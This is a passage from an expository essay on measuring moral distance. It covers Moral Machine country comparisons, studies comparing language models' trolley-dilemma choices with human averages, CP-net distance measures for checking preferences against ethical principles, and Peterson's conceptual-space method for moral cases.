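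The team also measured how far each country's moral preferences were from those of the United States. On their scale, which runs from 0 to about 6, Canada, Australia and Britain are among the closest countries, and Japan, Madagascar and Brunei are among the farthest.

Awad and colleagues compared this moral distance with cultural distance and found the correlation of 0.49 mentioned earlier. Cultural distance is based on countries' answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and runs from 0 for identical patterns of answers to 1 for completely different ones. After allowing for physical distance, an extra 0.1 of cultural distance goes with roughly an extra 0.9 of moral distance.

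Moral distance also tends to rise with genetic distance, with a rank correlation of 0.58. The genetic measure uses genes that don't affect behaviour, so the researchers treat it as a sign of how long ago two populations separated, and so how much history they share. But in a regression covering 96 countries, genetic and physical distance together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in moral distance.

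All these figures use one country as the reference point. If two countries are each 3 away from the United States, they could be anywhere from 0 to 6 apart, by the triangle inequality. The correlation therefore can't show whether, say, Japan and Brazil disagree because their cultures differ.

### What the number hides

Standardising can change which countries look close. Suppose B differs from A only on age, by 0.10, and C differs from A only on staying on course, by 0.06. C is closer to A on the raw figures. But if the standard deviation across countries is 0.05 for age effects and 0.02 for staying-on-course effects, B is 2 standard deviations from A and C is 3, so B is closer. Standardising therefore lets a feature that hardly affects anyone's choices count as much as the number of deaths.

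Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, use another kind of rescaling, taken from the Moral Machine's website. The country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68 on sparing more characters, although Japanese players also preferred to save the larger group. These scores depend heavily on the two countries at the ends of the scale. Adding one country with a preference weak enough to double the range would halve every gap between the existing countries.

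The distance also depends on which features are included. Suppose country D has the same effects as A for numbers and age, but an effect of 0.65 for lawful pedestrians. D is then 0.40 from A, farther than B, which is 0.30 away. If researchers left out the crossing signal, D would be 0 from A and B would be 0.22 away.

Correlated preferences cause a related problem. Across countries, the preference for sparing more characters and the preference for sparing the young have a correlation of 0.65. If both partly reflect one underlying attitude, Euclidean distance counts that attitude twice.

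Small samples make countries look farther apart than they are, because squared errors can't cancel out. A country with about 100 players would have a standard error of roughly 0.06 on each of the six effects that describe the characters. Even if its people agreed perfectly with Americans, it would typically appear about 0.15 away from them on those six effects. If effects vary between countries by about 0.05, that is a standardised distance of 3, half the team's scale. Brunei has fewer than half a million people, so part of its apparent distance may be noise.

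Equal distances can also come from very different disagreements. Suppose the public has an effect of 0.1 for sparing women and 0.5 for sparing the young. One car has the same effects except for −0.2 on women, so it favours men. Another has the same effects except for 0.8 on the young, so it exaggerates the public's preference. Both cars are 0.3 from the public, although only the first reverses one of the public's preferences.

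Finally, distance and angle can disagree about which of two cars is closer to the public.

| | More characters | The young | Lawful pedestrians | Distance from public | Angle from public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Car P | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0° |
| Car Q | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 27° |

Car Q is less than half as far from the public as car P in Euclidean distance. But if designers use these vectors as weights and each car always takes the higher-scoring option, car P makes the choice that the public's own weights would give in every dilemma. Car Q makes a different choice in about 15 per cent of them, according to the angle formula of Feffer and colleagues. Angle is therefore better for predicting what such a car would do. Euclidean distance is better for comparing how often two populations make each choice, because it also reflects the strength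 of their preferences.

### Comparing language models with people

Engineers have begun to explore using language models in self-driving cars, so researchers have measured how far the models' answers are from those of Moral Machine players. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the game's pictures into text and generated 50,000 dilemmas. He gave them all to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, and gave 10,000 to GPT-4. He calculated each model's nine AMCEs and their Euclidean distance from the worldwide human figures. The two OpenAI models were closest and PaLM 2 was farthest. GPT-4's preferences were mostly in the same direction as people's, but stronger.

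bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models. The table gives some of the results. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and a common measure of its size.

| Models | Distance from the average human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Llama 3 to 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.7–0.8 |
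| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.9–1.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 to 3.2, 1–8 billion parameters | 0.8–1.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2.0 |

As a baseline, a model that answered at random would have an effect of zero on every feature. Using the rounded human effects in the study, I calculate that its distance from the average human would be between 1.1 and 1.2. Claude 3 Opus and many of the small models were therefore no closer to the average human than a model answering at random.

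GPT-4's distance from people comes mostly from stronger preferences in the same direction. Its effects for sparing humans and for sparing larger groups were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. Its effects for sparing women, lawful pedestrians and pedestrians in general were also about 0.3 or 0.4 higher than people's. It reversed the human preference only on fitness, slightly favouring larger people. Together these six gaps give a distance of about 0.78, which is nearly all of the total. Claude 3 Opus, by contrast, reversed the human preference on fitness, status and passengers.

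Newer versions weren't reliably closer. Across successive versions of Meta's model with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the distance fell from 1.1 to 0.8 and then rose to 1.6. One update to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed an effect of 0.7 in favour of passengers to 0.7 in favour of pedestrians. If a carmaker relied on such a model, a routine update could reverse whom its cars protect.

Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Takemoto examined this trend in his January 2026 scaling study of 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to an estimated 1,000 billion parameters. Each standard model judged 10,000 dilemmas, and each one that reasons at length before answering judged 5,000. Distance $D$ fell with size $S$ roughly as

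$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21 per cent closer to people, since $10^{-0.10}$ is 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size explained half of the variation between models on this scale. Extended reasoning also brought models closer to people, especially small models, while release date made no clear difference after accounting for size. But 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to rule out gradual progress, and today's leading models came later.

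### Other languages and other countries

Those studies compared each model with a worldwide average. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, asked whether a model's answers change with the language of the question. They wrote 460 dilemmas, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented the options in both orders to 19 models. Their vectors cover six features, leaving out swerving, passengers and the crossing signal. For each feature, the vectors record the share of choices that match the preference instead of the AMCE.

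The largest possible distance on this scale is $\sqrt{6}$, about 2.45. Only three models scored below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. A score of 0.6 here is a larger distance than GPT-4's 0.6 in the other study. When a player must spare one of two groups, a gap of 0.1 in shares equals a gap of 0.2 in AMCEs, so 0.6 here corresponds to 1.2 there, even though this study compares fewer features. If the human shares match the Moral Machine's worldwide effects, choosing by coin flip would score about 0.53.

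The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. It did clearly better than chance in Chinese but not in English or Spanish. Most models did about as well in languages with few speakers as in widely spoken ones. The correlation between how strongly a model favoured women and its overall score was 0.87, so leaving out gender could have changed the ranking considerably.

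Ng and Kasneci tested whether models adapt to different countries at all. They replaced the crash dilemma with one in which a robot must decide whom to help first, such as three care-home residents or one. They gave these cases to four models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. A country's rescaled score and a model's share of choices are in different units, so they compared only the order of the countries, using a rank correlation.

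Across 57,600 decisions the correlation was 0.086, so the models' order was almost unrelated to the Moral Machine's. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, had the highest correlation, at 0.315. In nearly half the cases that set a larger group against a smaller one, a model behaved identically in all four countries. Choosing whom a robot helps first is much less serious than choosing who dies, so people in these countries might not rank the same way in the robot's situation either. Still, a model can be fairly close to the average human without reflecting any of the differences between countries.

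### Why a close match isn't good judgement

The average human answer includes preferences that people reject on reflection. Moral Machine players favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas, but on the sliders they mostly asked for equal treatment. A model that ignores status is therefore farther from the average human answer than one that copies the bias.

Suppose a car ignored age, gender, fitness and status, as Germany's rules require, and matched the human average on everything else. By my calculation from the rounded effects, the car would be 0.62 from the average human, slightly farther than the closest version of GPT-4. Jin and colleagues treat the human data as a description of what people chose, not as a guide to how machines should act.

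Matching the average can require a model to be inconsistent. Players spared the young about three quarters of the time, partly because people's views differ and partly because the circumstances varied. A single model could match that figure by choosing at random, with no reason for sparing a child in one crash and an elderly person in the next. Conversely, Jin and colleagues fault GPT-4o Mini, the model farthest from people in their study, for always saving humans before pets, even though Germany's ethics commission asked for that priority.

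A distance also doesn't measure a model's reasons. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it had spared less fit people instead of athletes, it often answered that fewer people would die, although the groups were the same size. It gave the same reason when it had saved the smaller group.

Models can also give the same answer for different reasons. Lu and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff and another to choose based on what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both consistently answered that a car should save more lives. When the researchers asked about buying such a car if a relative would be inside, the self-interested version expressed less willingness to buy one, while the other version's answer did not change.

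## How far is a set of preferences from an ethical principle?

Germany's ethics commission put people before animals without saying how much more a person counts. Without weights, nobody can calculate the rule's Euclidean distance from a person's preferences. But the rule does give an order, since it ranks hitting a dog as better than hitting a person. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) develops a way to measure how far apart two orderings are. One might be a person's preferences, and the other an ethical principle, a law or a company's priorities.

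The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1974 that morality requires people to judge preferences, and so to rank different preference orderings. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, suggest doing this with a reference ordering that represents a moral code. Preferences rank higher the closer they are to the reference.

### Writing a principle as a CP-net

A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) is a compact way to write down a preference ordering (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, *CP-nets*, 2011). It consists of statements such as "if the meal is meat, I prefer red wine to white" and a diagram of which preferences depend on which features. Each statement assumes that other things are equal, so this one compares meat meals that differ only in the wine.

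Suppose an ethical principle for a self-driving car has three parts, starting with the most important:

- Fewer deaths are better than more.
- Sparing people who obey the law is better than hitting them.
- Staying in lane is better than swerving.

Three yes-or-no features give eight possible outcomes. The table ranks them by comparing deaths first, then lawfulness, then the lane.

| Rank | Deaths | Law-abiding people | Lane |
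|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer | Spared | Stays |
| 2 | Fewer | Spared | Swerves |
| 3 | Fewer | Hit | Stays |
| 4 | Fewer | Hit | Swerves |
| 5 | More | Spared | Stays |
| 6 | More | Spared | Swerves |
| 7 | More | Hit | Stays |
| 8 | More | Hit | Swerves |

A CP-net can also include conditions. Ines, for example, accepts the principle with one exception. If the car is going to hit law-abiding people anyway, she would rather it swerved, because swerving would at least be an attempt to avoid them. Her preference about the lane therefore depends on who gets hit.

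The three statements don't determine the whole table, because a CP-net doesn't separately record which feature matters most. One outcome is better than another only if you can get from the first to the second by changing one feature at a time, each time for the worse. Rank 1 is better than rank 4 because hitting the law-abiding makes things worse and swerving makes them worse again. But going from rank 4 to rank 5 makes one feature worse and two better, so those outcomes are incomparable. The statements rank 19 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight outcomes and leave the other nine incomparable.

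Loreggia, Rossi and Venable see several advantages in writing ethical principles this way. People don't have to put numbers on their moral views, and the statements can reflect how people's judgements depend on context. Software that follows explicit statements can also show why it ranked one action as more ethical than another, which may be impossible for a model trained on examples.

### Counting the pairs in opposite order

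The *Kendall tau distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs of options they put in opposite order. When Ana, Ben and Carla ranked what the car should do at the crossing, Ana put swerving first, choosing at random second and staying last. Ben ranked her last two options the other way round, so he and Ana are 1 apart. Carla ranked Ana's first two the other way round, so she and Ana are also 1 apart, while Ben and Carla are 2 apart. With three options, the distance can't be more than 3.

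CP-nets need an extension of this idea, because one ordering may rank a pair that the other leaves incomparable. Loreggia and colleagues borrow a penalty $p$ that Fagin and others had used for rankings with ties, a version that *Partial rankings* (2018) sets out. Each pair of outcomes adds to the distance as follows:

- 0 if both orderings rank the pair the same way, or neither ranks it
- 1 if they rank it in opposite ways
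- $p$ if only one of them ranks it

The penalty $p$ must be at least 0.5 and less than 1. Suppose one person prefers swerving to staying, another prefers staying, and a third has no view. The first two are 1 apart, and each is $p$ from the third. If $p$ were 0.4, the distance between the first two by way of the third would be only 0.8, less than the direct distance of 1, which would break the triangle inequality. Keeping $p$ below 1 makes contradicting a preference count for more than having no view.

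Loreggia and colleagues divide the total by the number of pairs that at least one of the orderings ranks, which gives a figure between 0 and 1. Jonas, for example, accepts the principle's first two statements but prefers swerving to staying in lane. Going by the statements alone, his ordering and the principle's rank four pairs in opposite ways, and another ten pairs are ranked in only one ordering. With $p$ at 0.5, the total is 4 + (10 × 0.5) = 9. Together the two orderings rank 24 pairs, so the distance is 9 ÷ 24, or 0.375.

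Someone who reversed the first statement, preferring more deaths to fewer, would also be exactly 0.375 away. The exact distance treats all three features alike because the statements don't depend on each other.

### Why the exact distance takes so long

Each extra feature doubles the number of outcomes and so roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Nine features give 512 outcomes and 130,816 pairs.

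Comparing even a single pair of outcomes can be difficult. For a CP-net without circular dependencies, software can find the best outcome quickly by going through the features and picking the preferred value of each. But *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that deciding which of two given outcomes is better is *NP-hard*, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which is thought to be harder still, if preferences can depend on each other in a circle. Loreggia and colleagues show that even checking whether two CP-nets are at distance zero has no fast general method unless P = NP, which is an unsolved question in computer science.

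Loreggia, Rossi and Venable worry that comparing two options could take too long for a machine that must choose at once between two catastrophic outcomes. Designers can reduce this problem by keeping the structure simple. If the features are yes-or-no and their dependencies form a tree, the time grows only in proportion to the number of features. A designer could also rank every outcome in advance, as in the table of eight outcomes, so that the car only has to look up its options.

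### Two shortcuts

*O-CPD* (O-legal CP-net distance) doesn't require listing the outcomes. It requires both CP-nets to share an order of features in which preferences about each feature depend only on earlier features. This order turns each CP-net into a complete ranking of outcomes, like the table. O-CPD is the share of all pairs of outcomes that the two rankings put in opposite order.

Reversing the principle's first statement swaps the top four outcomes with the bottom four. This inverts every pair with one outcome from each half, which is 4 × 4 = 16 of the 28 pairs, so the distance is 16/28, or 0.57. Reversing the last statement, as Jonas did, swaps only ranks 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. This inverts four pairs, so the distance is 4/28, or 0.14.

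Software can calculate these numbers from the statements. With $m$ yes-or-no features, a statement that differs between the two CP-nets inverts

$$2^{\,f+(m-1)-k}$$

pairs, where $f$ is the number of features that come later in the order and $k$ is the number of features the statement depends on. For deaths this is $2^{2+2-0}=16$, and for the lane it is $2^{0+2-0}=4$. Ines differs from the principle only when the car hits the law-abiding, so her statement depends on one feature and inverts $2^{0+2-1}=2$ pairs. Her distance is 2 ÷ 28, or 0.07. If two CP-nets have different conditions, the software first copies statements until both have the same ones, which doesn't change either ordering.

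*I-CPD* (induced CP-net distance) doesn't need a shared order of features. It counts the pairs that each differing statement directly inverts, and gives more weight to a feature if other features depend on it. In the example, no feature depends on another, so reversing any statement inverts four of 12 pairs.

| Statement reversed | Exact distance | O-CPD | I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | 0.375 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
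| Sparing the law-abiding | 0.375 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Staying in lane | 0.375 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

I-CPD is closer to the exact distance here, but O-CPD's result makes more moral sense, because preferring more deaths is worse than preferring to swerve. That result depends entirely on the order in which the designer listed the features. The three features are independent, so the designer could have listed them in any order. If the lane had come first and deaths last, O-CPD would have given preferring more deaths a distance of only 0.14.

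### How accurate are the shortcuts?

Loreggia and colleagues had no suitable data from real people, so they generated 1,000 random CP-nets for each number of features from two to nine. They repeatedly took three CP-nets and asked which of two was closer to the third. O-CPD contradicted the exact distance about 9 per cent of the time, and I-CPD about 13 per cent. Both did better than measures that only compared the lists of statements.

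Computing the exact distance between two CP-nets with nine features took about 33 seconds, while either shortcut took 27 milliseconds. A carmaker checking a rule in advance could easily wait 33 seconds, but if the time quadrupled with each extra feature, as the number of pairs does, 15 features would take about a day and a half and 23 about 280 years.

The researchers also report that the average error was never more than 10 per cent, but their formula lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In the table, O-CPD is 52 per cent too high for deaths, 24 per cent too low for lawfulness and 62 per cent too low for the lane, yet the average of these errors is only 11 per cent too low. The figures of 9 and 13 per cent are therefore a better guide, though people's moral preferences may not resemble random CP-nets.

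A neural network can learn to estimate the distance instead. Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *CPMETRIC*, trained one on pairs of random CP-nets whose exact distances they had computed. Their network, CPMetric, has two identical parts that each turn a CP-net into a list of numbers, and further layers estimate the distance from both lists. For CP-nets with seven features, its best version was off by 0.025 on average, compared with 0.037 for I-CPD. It decided which of two CP-nets was closer to a third in 0.14 milliseconds, while I-CPD took 4.65.

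The network generalised well, considering that it trained on pairs drawn from only 900 of the more than 10⁴⁰ CP-nets possible with seven features. But producing its training data still required the slow exact method. Most random pairs were also a middling distance apart, so the network trained on few pairs that almost agree, which matter most when checking whether preferences comply with a principle. Its design also doesn't guarantee a true distance, since swapping the order of two CP-nets could change the result.

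### How close is close enough?

*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes using the distance to decide when software may follow a person's preferences. One CP-net represents the preferences and another represents the ethical principle. If the distance between them is below a threshold, the software follows the preferences. Otherwise it works down the person's ranking until it finds an acceptable compromise, using a second threshold for the distance between individual decisions.

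Rossi and Loreggia (2019) point out in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities* that different people can supply the two CP-nets if they are kept separate. A car's owner could supply the preferences and a regulator the principle. This would be much like the ethical knob of Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor with a legal limit on how far it turns.

Suppose Kira wants the car to spare people who step out illegally, because so many of them are children, and would also prefer it to swerve. She reverses the second and third statements, so her O-CPD from the principle is (8 + 4) ÷ 28, or 0.43. If the first threshold is 0.3, this distance is too large for the car to simply follow her preferences. Suppose also that the second threshold allows any outcome that differs from the principle's best outcome on at most one feature. Kira's favourite outcome, rank 4 in the table, differs on two. Her next choice, rank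 3, differs only on whether the car hits law-abiding people, so the software accepts it. The software never considers rank 2, which also differs on one feature and is better under the principle. A second threshold that doesn't account for the importance of each feature can therefore undo the effect of the first.

The first threshold also has a problem, because it allows preferences to override the principle when the overall conflict between them is small. Jonas's distance of 0.14 is well within the threshold, so his car would swerve whenever the deaths and the lawfulness of the victims were equal, although the principle favours staying in lane. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), a one-page summary of the same line of work, holds that principles should override preferences when the two conflict.

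How small a conflict looks also depends on how many features the principle covers. Reversing the preference on the last of $m$ independent features gives an O-CPD of $1/(2^m-1)$. If the last of ten features were keeping off the pavement, an owner who preferred driving on the pavement would be less than 0.001 from the principle. No workable threshold would detect so small a distance, so anything the car must never do should be a hard constraint rather than a preference.

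In a set of slides, Rossi proposes instead merging the two CP-nets and giving priority to the moral one. Preferences then decide only where they are consistent with the ethical theory. This removes the threshold and fits better with the idea that principles override preferences. If the principle already ranks nearly everything, the owner has very little choice, but that may be an advantage in decisions about whom a car kills.

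Rossi and Mattei ask who should decide the ethical principles, since these differ between cultures and change over time. They want consumer groups, civil society and policymakers to take part in the discussion. The threshold needs the same scrutiny. A threshold of 0.2 would admit Jonas but exclude anyone who reversed the statement about lawfulness, while 0.6 would admit someone who preferred more deaths. A carmaker would have a commercial reason to set it high, because more customers could then have the car they want. If a regulator set it, few legislators or voters could tell what 0.2 meant, so the regulator should also publish the worst decisions the threshold would permit.

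### When a duty has already been broken

In a fatal dilemma, every option violates the duty not to kill. A *contrary-to-duty* norm applies once somebody has broken another duty, such as the duty to apologise after breaking a promise. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a town that forbids dogs. Anyone who has a dog anyway must put up a fence, and nobody else may have a fence.

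Standard logic for obligations can't represent this. It treats something as obligatory only if it is true in every perfect world, meaning a world where everyone does everything they should. No perfect version of the town contains a dog, so none contains a fence, and under this logic there is no duty to put one up. A CP-net can represent the duty because it also ranks imperfect worlds.

The same structure works for a car that should not hit anyone, should stop if it does, and otherwise should not stop in traffic. The CP-net ranks all four outcomes:

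1. The car hits nobody and drives on.
2. The car hits nobody but stops.
3. The car hits somebody and stops.
4. The car hits somebody and drives on.

When a car can't avoid killing someone, its secondary duty might be to kill as few people as possible. Unlike a hard ban on killing, this CP-net still identifies which option the car should take. The format doesn't determine what the secondary duty should be, so a philosopher who opposed redirecting harm could just as easily write a different one.

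Calegari and colleagues also use CP-nets to separate two kinds of permission. The town explicitly allows people to have a cat or not, so the CP-net treats the two options as equally good. The town has no rule about bobcats, so having one and not having one are incomparable. A resident might think he may keep a bobcat because nothing forbids it, while the mayor thinks he should have asked. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* similarly distinguishes options that voters consider tied from options they can't compare. Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues (2022) later rebuilt the approach with a more general kind of CP-net in *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets*.

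The distance can be misleading when a principle leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Suppose a principle covers only deaths, so it ranks just the four pairs that differ in nothing else. Someone who agrees with it completely, but also wants to spare the law-abiding and stay in lane, ranks 19 pairs. The 15 pairs that the principle doesn't rank each add a penalty of 0.5, so the distance is 7.5 ÷ 19, or 0.39. That is slightly more than the distance of 0.375 between a principle with all three parts and someone who prefers more deaths. A compliance check should therefore count only the pairs that the principle ranks.

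### Finding the nearest agreement

The same distances can help to choose between voting rules. In *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko study rules that find the closest election in which the voters agree and choose its winner. Ana, Ben and Carla could agree on Ana's ranking if Ben and Carla each swapped one pair of neighbouring options. No other ranking needs so few swaps, so swerving wins. This method is the *Kemeny rule*, which picks the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance from the voters' rankings. It is easy to apply to three options, but *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) shows that it becomes computationally hard with many options, even for three voters.

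Loreggia and colleagues apply this idea, called *distance rationalisation*, to voters with CP-nets. In *sequential plurality voting*, people vote on one feature at a time, and their later votes can depend on the earlier results. They might first choose between fewer and more deaths, then decide about lawfulness, and finally about the lane. The researchers prove that the winner is the best outcome in the nearest election where everyone has the same CP-net, with distance measured by O-CPD. Each differing statement adds separately to O-CPD, so the smallest change that brings agreement on a statement is to switch the minority to the majority's view.

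This gives a reason for voting on features, but not a strong one. If three voters each depart from the majority on a different feature, the winner is an outcome that none of them ranks first. Elkind and colleagues also cite proofs that practically any voting rule can be justified this way unless there are restrictions on the distance and on what counts as agreement. The justification is therefore only as good as the distance, and O-CPD depends on an order of features that somebody has to choose.

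### What the distance leaves out

The most serious omission is which preference takes priority. One philosopher might tell the car to minimise deaths and stay in lane only to break ties, while another tells it to stay in lane whatever the number of deaths. Both can accept all three of the principle's statements because, other things being equal, both prefer fewer deaths and both prefer staying in lane. Their CP-nets are therefore identical, and the distance between them is zero. But when the brakes fail at the crossing, the first philosopher would have the car swerve and kill its passenger, and the second would have it stay in lane and kill three pedestrians.

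Suppose the first philosopher ranks the features in the order deaths, lawfulness, lane, and the second ranks them in reverse. Their full rankings of the eight outcomes would put eight of the 28 pairs in opposite order. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable recognise that CP-nets can't represent every ordering, and so may only approximate the true ethical one. Other formats, such as lexicographic preference trees, do record which feature comes first, and researchers have developed distances for them too. They seem a better choice for self-driving cars, since much of the philosophical argument is about priority.

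The distance also ignores how serious a violation is. "Fewer deaths" is a yes-or-no feature, so choosing one extra death counts the same as choosing ten, and the ordering cannot represent a 1 per cent risk of killing someone. Kumar and Vassilvitskii, in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, criticise the Kendall tau distance for a related reason. When a search engine ranks documents, a mistake should count for more if it misplaces an important document or occurs near the top of the list, so they add weights for importance and position. A version for cars could give more weight to pairs that differ by more deaths, but the designer would then need the numbers that CP-nets were meant to avoid.

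Many pairs of outcomes will also never come up on the road. Alkhiri and Mouhoub, in *Constrained CP-nets Similarity*, study CP-nets with constraints that make some outcomes impossible. One of their measures compares the best possible outcomes under each CP-net by counting the features on which they differ. This is more relevant to a crash, when the car has perhaps two options and disagreement about the other six outcomes makes no difference.

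People who agree completely about outcomes might not share values. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) questions the common assumption that preferences are concrete expressions of values. One person might want the car to stay in its lane out of respect for bystanders, and another because swerving damages the tyres.

Finally, the principle itself may need exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people when it is acceptable to jump a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, and kept the answers of 301 participants who passed attention checks. Participants also estimated, among other things, how long each queue-jumper would delay the queue, how much that person would benefit, and what would happen if everybody did the same. The researchers suggest, for example, that it is probably acceptable for a customer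 who has dropped his soup spoon to go to the front for a new one, but not for someone who wants to buy a soda. They extended CP-nets so that a judgement can depend on such estimates as well as on fixed features.

They warn that explicit rules, such as never letting a self-driving car strike a person, can be too general for unusual cases. If a principle's CP-net leaves out an exception that nearly everyone accepts, someone who makes it will be farther from the principle than someone who applies the principle rigidly.

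## Can we measure how alike two moral cases are?

A rule's exceptions cover only the cases its author thought of. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests judging a difficult case by how closely it resembles cases that people already know how to judge. This requires measuring the distance between the cases themselves, not between sets of preferences or rankings. Peterson's *Moralens geometri* (2017) sets out the method in Swedish, and his book *The Ethics of Technology* (2017) gives the full version.

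Peterson starts from Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike. Anyone who thinks killing is wrong in one case and right in another should be able to name the morally relevant difference. Casuistry, a Catholic tradition of reasoning from case to case, relies on the same idea. Many medical ethicists apply several principles and weigh them against each other when they conflict, but Peterson complains that it is unclear what this weighing involves. He wants to measure similarity instead, so that ideally a single principle decides each case.

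He proposes five principles for decisions about technology. The table lists them, paraphrased from Verheyen and Peterson (2020), *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, with a typical case for each.

| Principle | A use of technology is right only if... | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | its benefits exceed its costs by more than any alternative's do | Which safety features to put in cars first |
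| Precaution | people take reasonable measures against uncertain but real threats | Launching the Challenger space shuttle despite an unproven warning |
| Sustainability | it doesn't significantly deplete resources in the long term | Replacing petrol with biofuel |
| Autonomy | it doesn't reduce the freedom or self-governance of those it affects | Internet censorship in China |
| Fairness | it doesn't lead to unfair inequalities between them | Broadband for rural North Dakota |

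### From ratings to a map

Peterson asked 583 of his students at Texas A&M University how morally similar ten such cases were. Between 30 and 52 students rated each pair on a scale from 0 (fully similar) to 7 (no moral similarity). Average ratings ranged from 0.9 for the most similar pair to 4.8 for the least similar.

*Multidimensional scaling* turns such ratings into a map. Software represents each case as a point and moves the points until the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. Peterson compares this to measuring the distances between ten cities along the curved surface of the Earth and then drawing them on flat paper, which always introduces some error.

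For example, three cases with distances of 3, 4 and 5 fit perfectly on a page, as the corners of a right-angled triangle. Four cases that are all 3 apart do not fit, because they need a third dimension. The best flat map is a square with sides of about 2.6 and diagonals of about 3.7. A measure called *stress* shows how bad the fit is:

$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum(\hat d_{ij}-d_{ij})^2}{\sum d_{ij}^2}}$$

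Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between cases $i$ and $j$ on the map, and $\hat d_{ij}$ is the distance implied by the ratings. A perfect map has a stress of 0, and the square's stress is about 0.17.

### Dividing the map between principles

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors models concepts as regions in a *conceptual space*, where similar things lie close together. Light blue, for example, is near ice blue and far from mahogany red. Children can learn the concept of a bird from a few typical examples, then classify a penguin as a bird because it is more like a crow than like a typical fish. Gärdenfors shows in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* that existing geometric algorithms can build and manage such categories.

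In Peterson's version, the typical examples are *paradigm cases*, where it is clear which moral principle applies. In his survey, 89.5 per cent of the students applied the precautionary principle to the Challenger launch. Each principle applies to every case that is closer to its paradigm case than to any other principle's. Dividing a space this way produces a *Voronoi tessellation*, whose borders run halfway between neighbouring paradigm cases.

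Suppose a robotaxi company has a software update that should prevent many crashes, but one engineer suspects, without data, that it will sometimes fail to detect cyclists in heavy rain. Should the company release the update now? This new case is at (2, 4) on an invented map.

| Paradigm case | Principle | Position | Distance from the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety features | Cost-benefit | (1, 1) | √(1² + 3²) = 3.16 |
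| Challenger launch | Precaution | (5, 4) | √(3² + 0²) = 3.00 |

The Challenger launch is slightly closer, so the company should take reasonable precautions, such as testing the software in the rain first. If the cost-benefit principle had applied, the company might have had to release the update at once, because each week of testing would lead to more deaths.

A principle can have more than one paradigm case. Another paradigm for precaution is whether to ban a solvent that causes cancer in animals but might not in people. Suppose this case lies at (6, 1), a distance of 5 from the update. If it were the only paradigm for precaution, the update would be closer to the cost-benefit case. The border can be drawn using either precaution paradigm, and the update falls under precaution in one of these two ways. Verheyen and Peterson treat this proportion, here a half, as a rough measure of how far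 the principle applies.

In a review of Peterson's *The Ethics of Technology*, Shea (2019) explains that Peterson regards actions in such overlapping regions as both right and wrong to some degree. Peterson later published a book on this view, *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023). But the company still has to decide whether to release the update, and knowing that releasing it would be partly right doesn't settle that decision.

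Peterson has two ways of locating a paradigm case. Researchers can choose it before drawing the map, as they might with the Challenger launch, or calculate it afterwards as the average position of all the cases to which most people applied a given principle. When he used the second method, the students' choice of principle nearly always matched the region in which the case lay. The only exceptions were two precaution cases, which fell in the regions for sustainability and fairness. The students' choices had already determined where the regions were, which makes this agreement less impressive.

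### Guiding a machine without a utility function

Peterson argues that engineers could build this method into autonomous systems without first specifying a *utility function*, which scores every outcome. A system would store some paradigm cases, find the one most like its current situation, and apply the corresponding principle. Its designers wouldn't have to settle whether utilitarianism is true. They could also follow moral theories that no ordinary utility function can represent, such as one that ranks some options as infinitely better than others.

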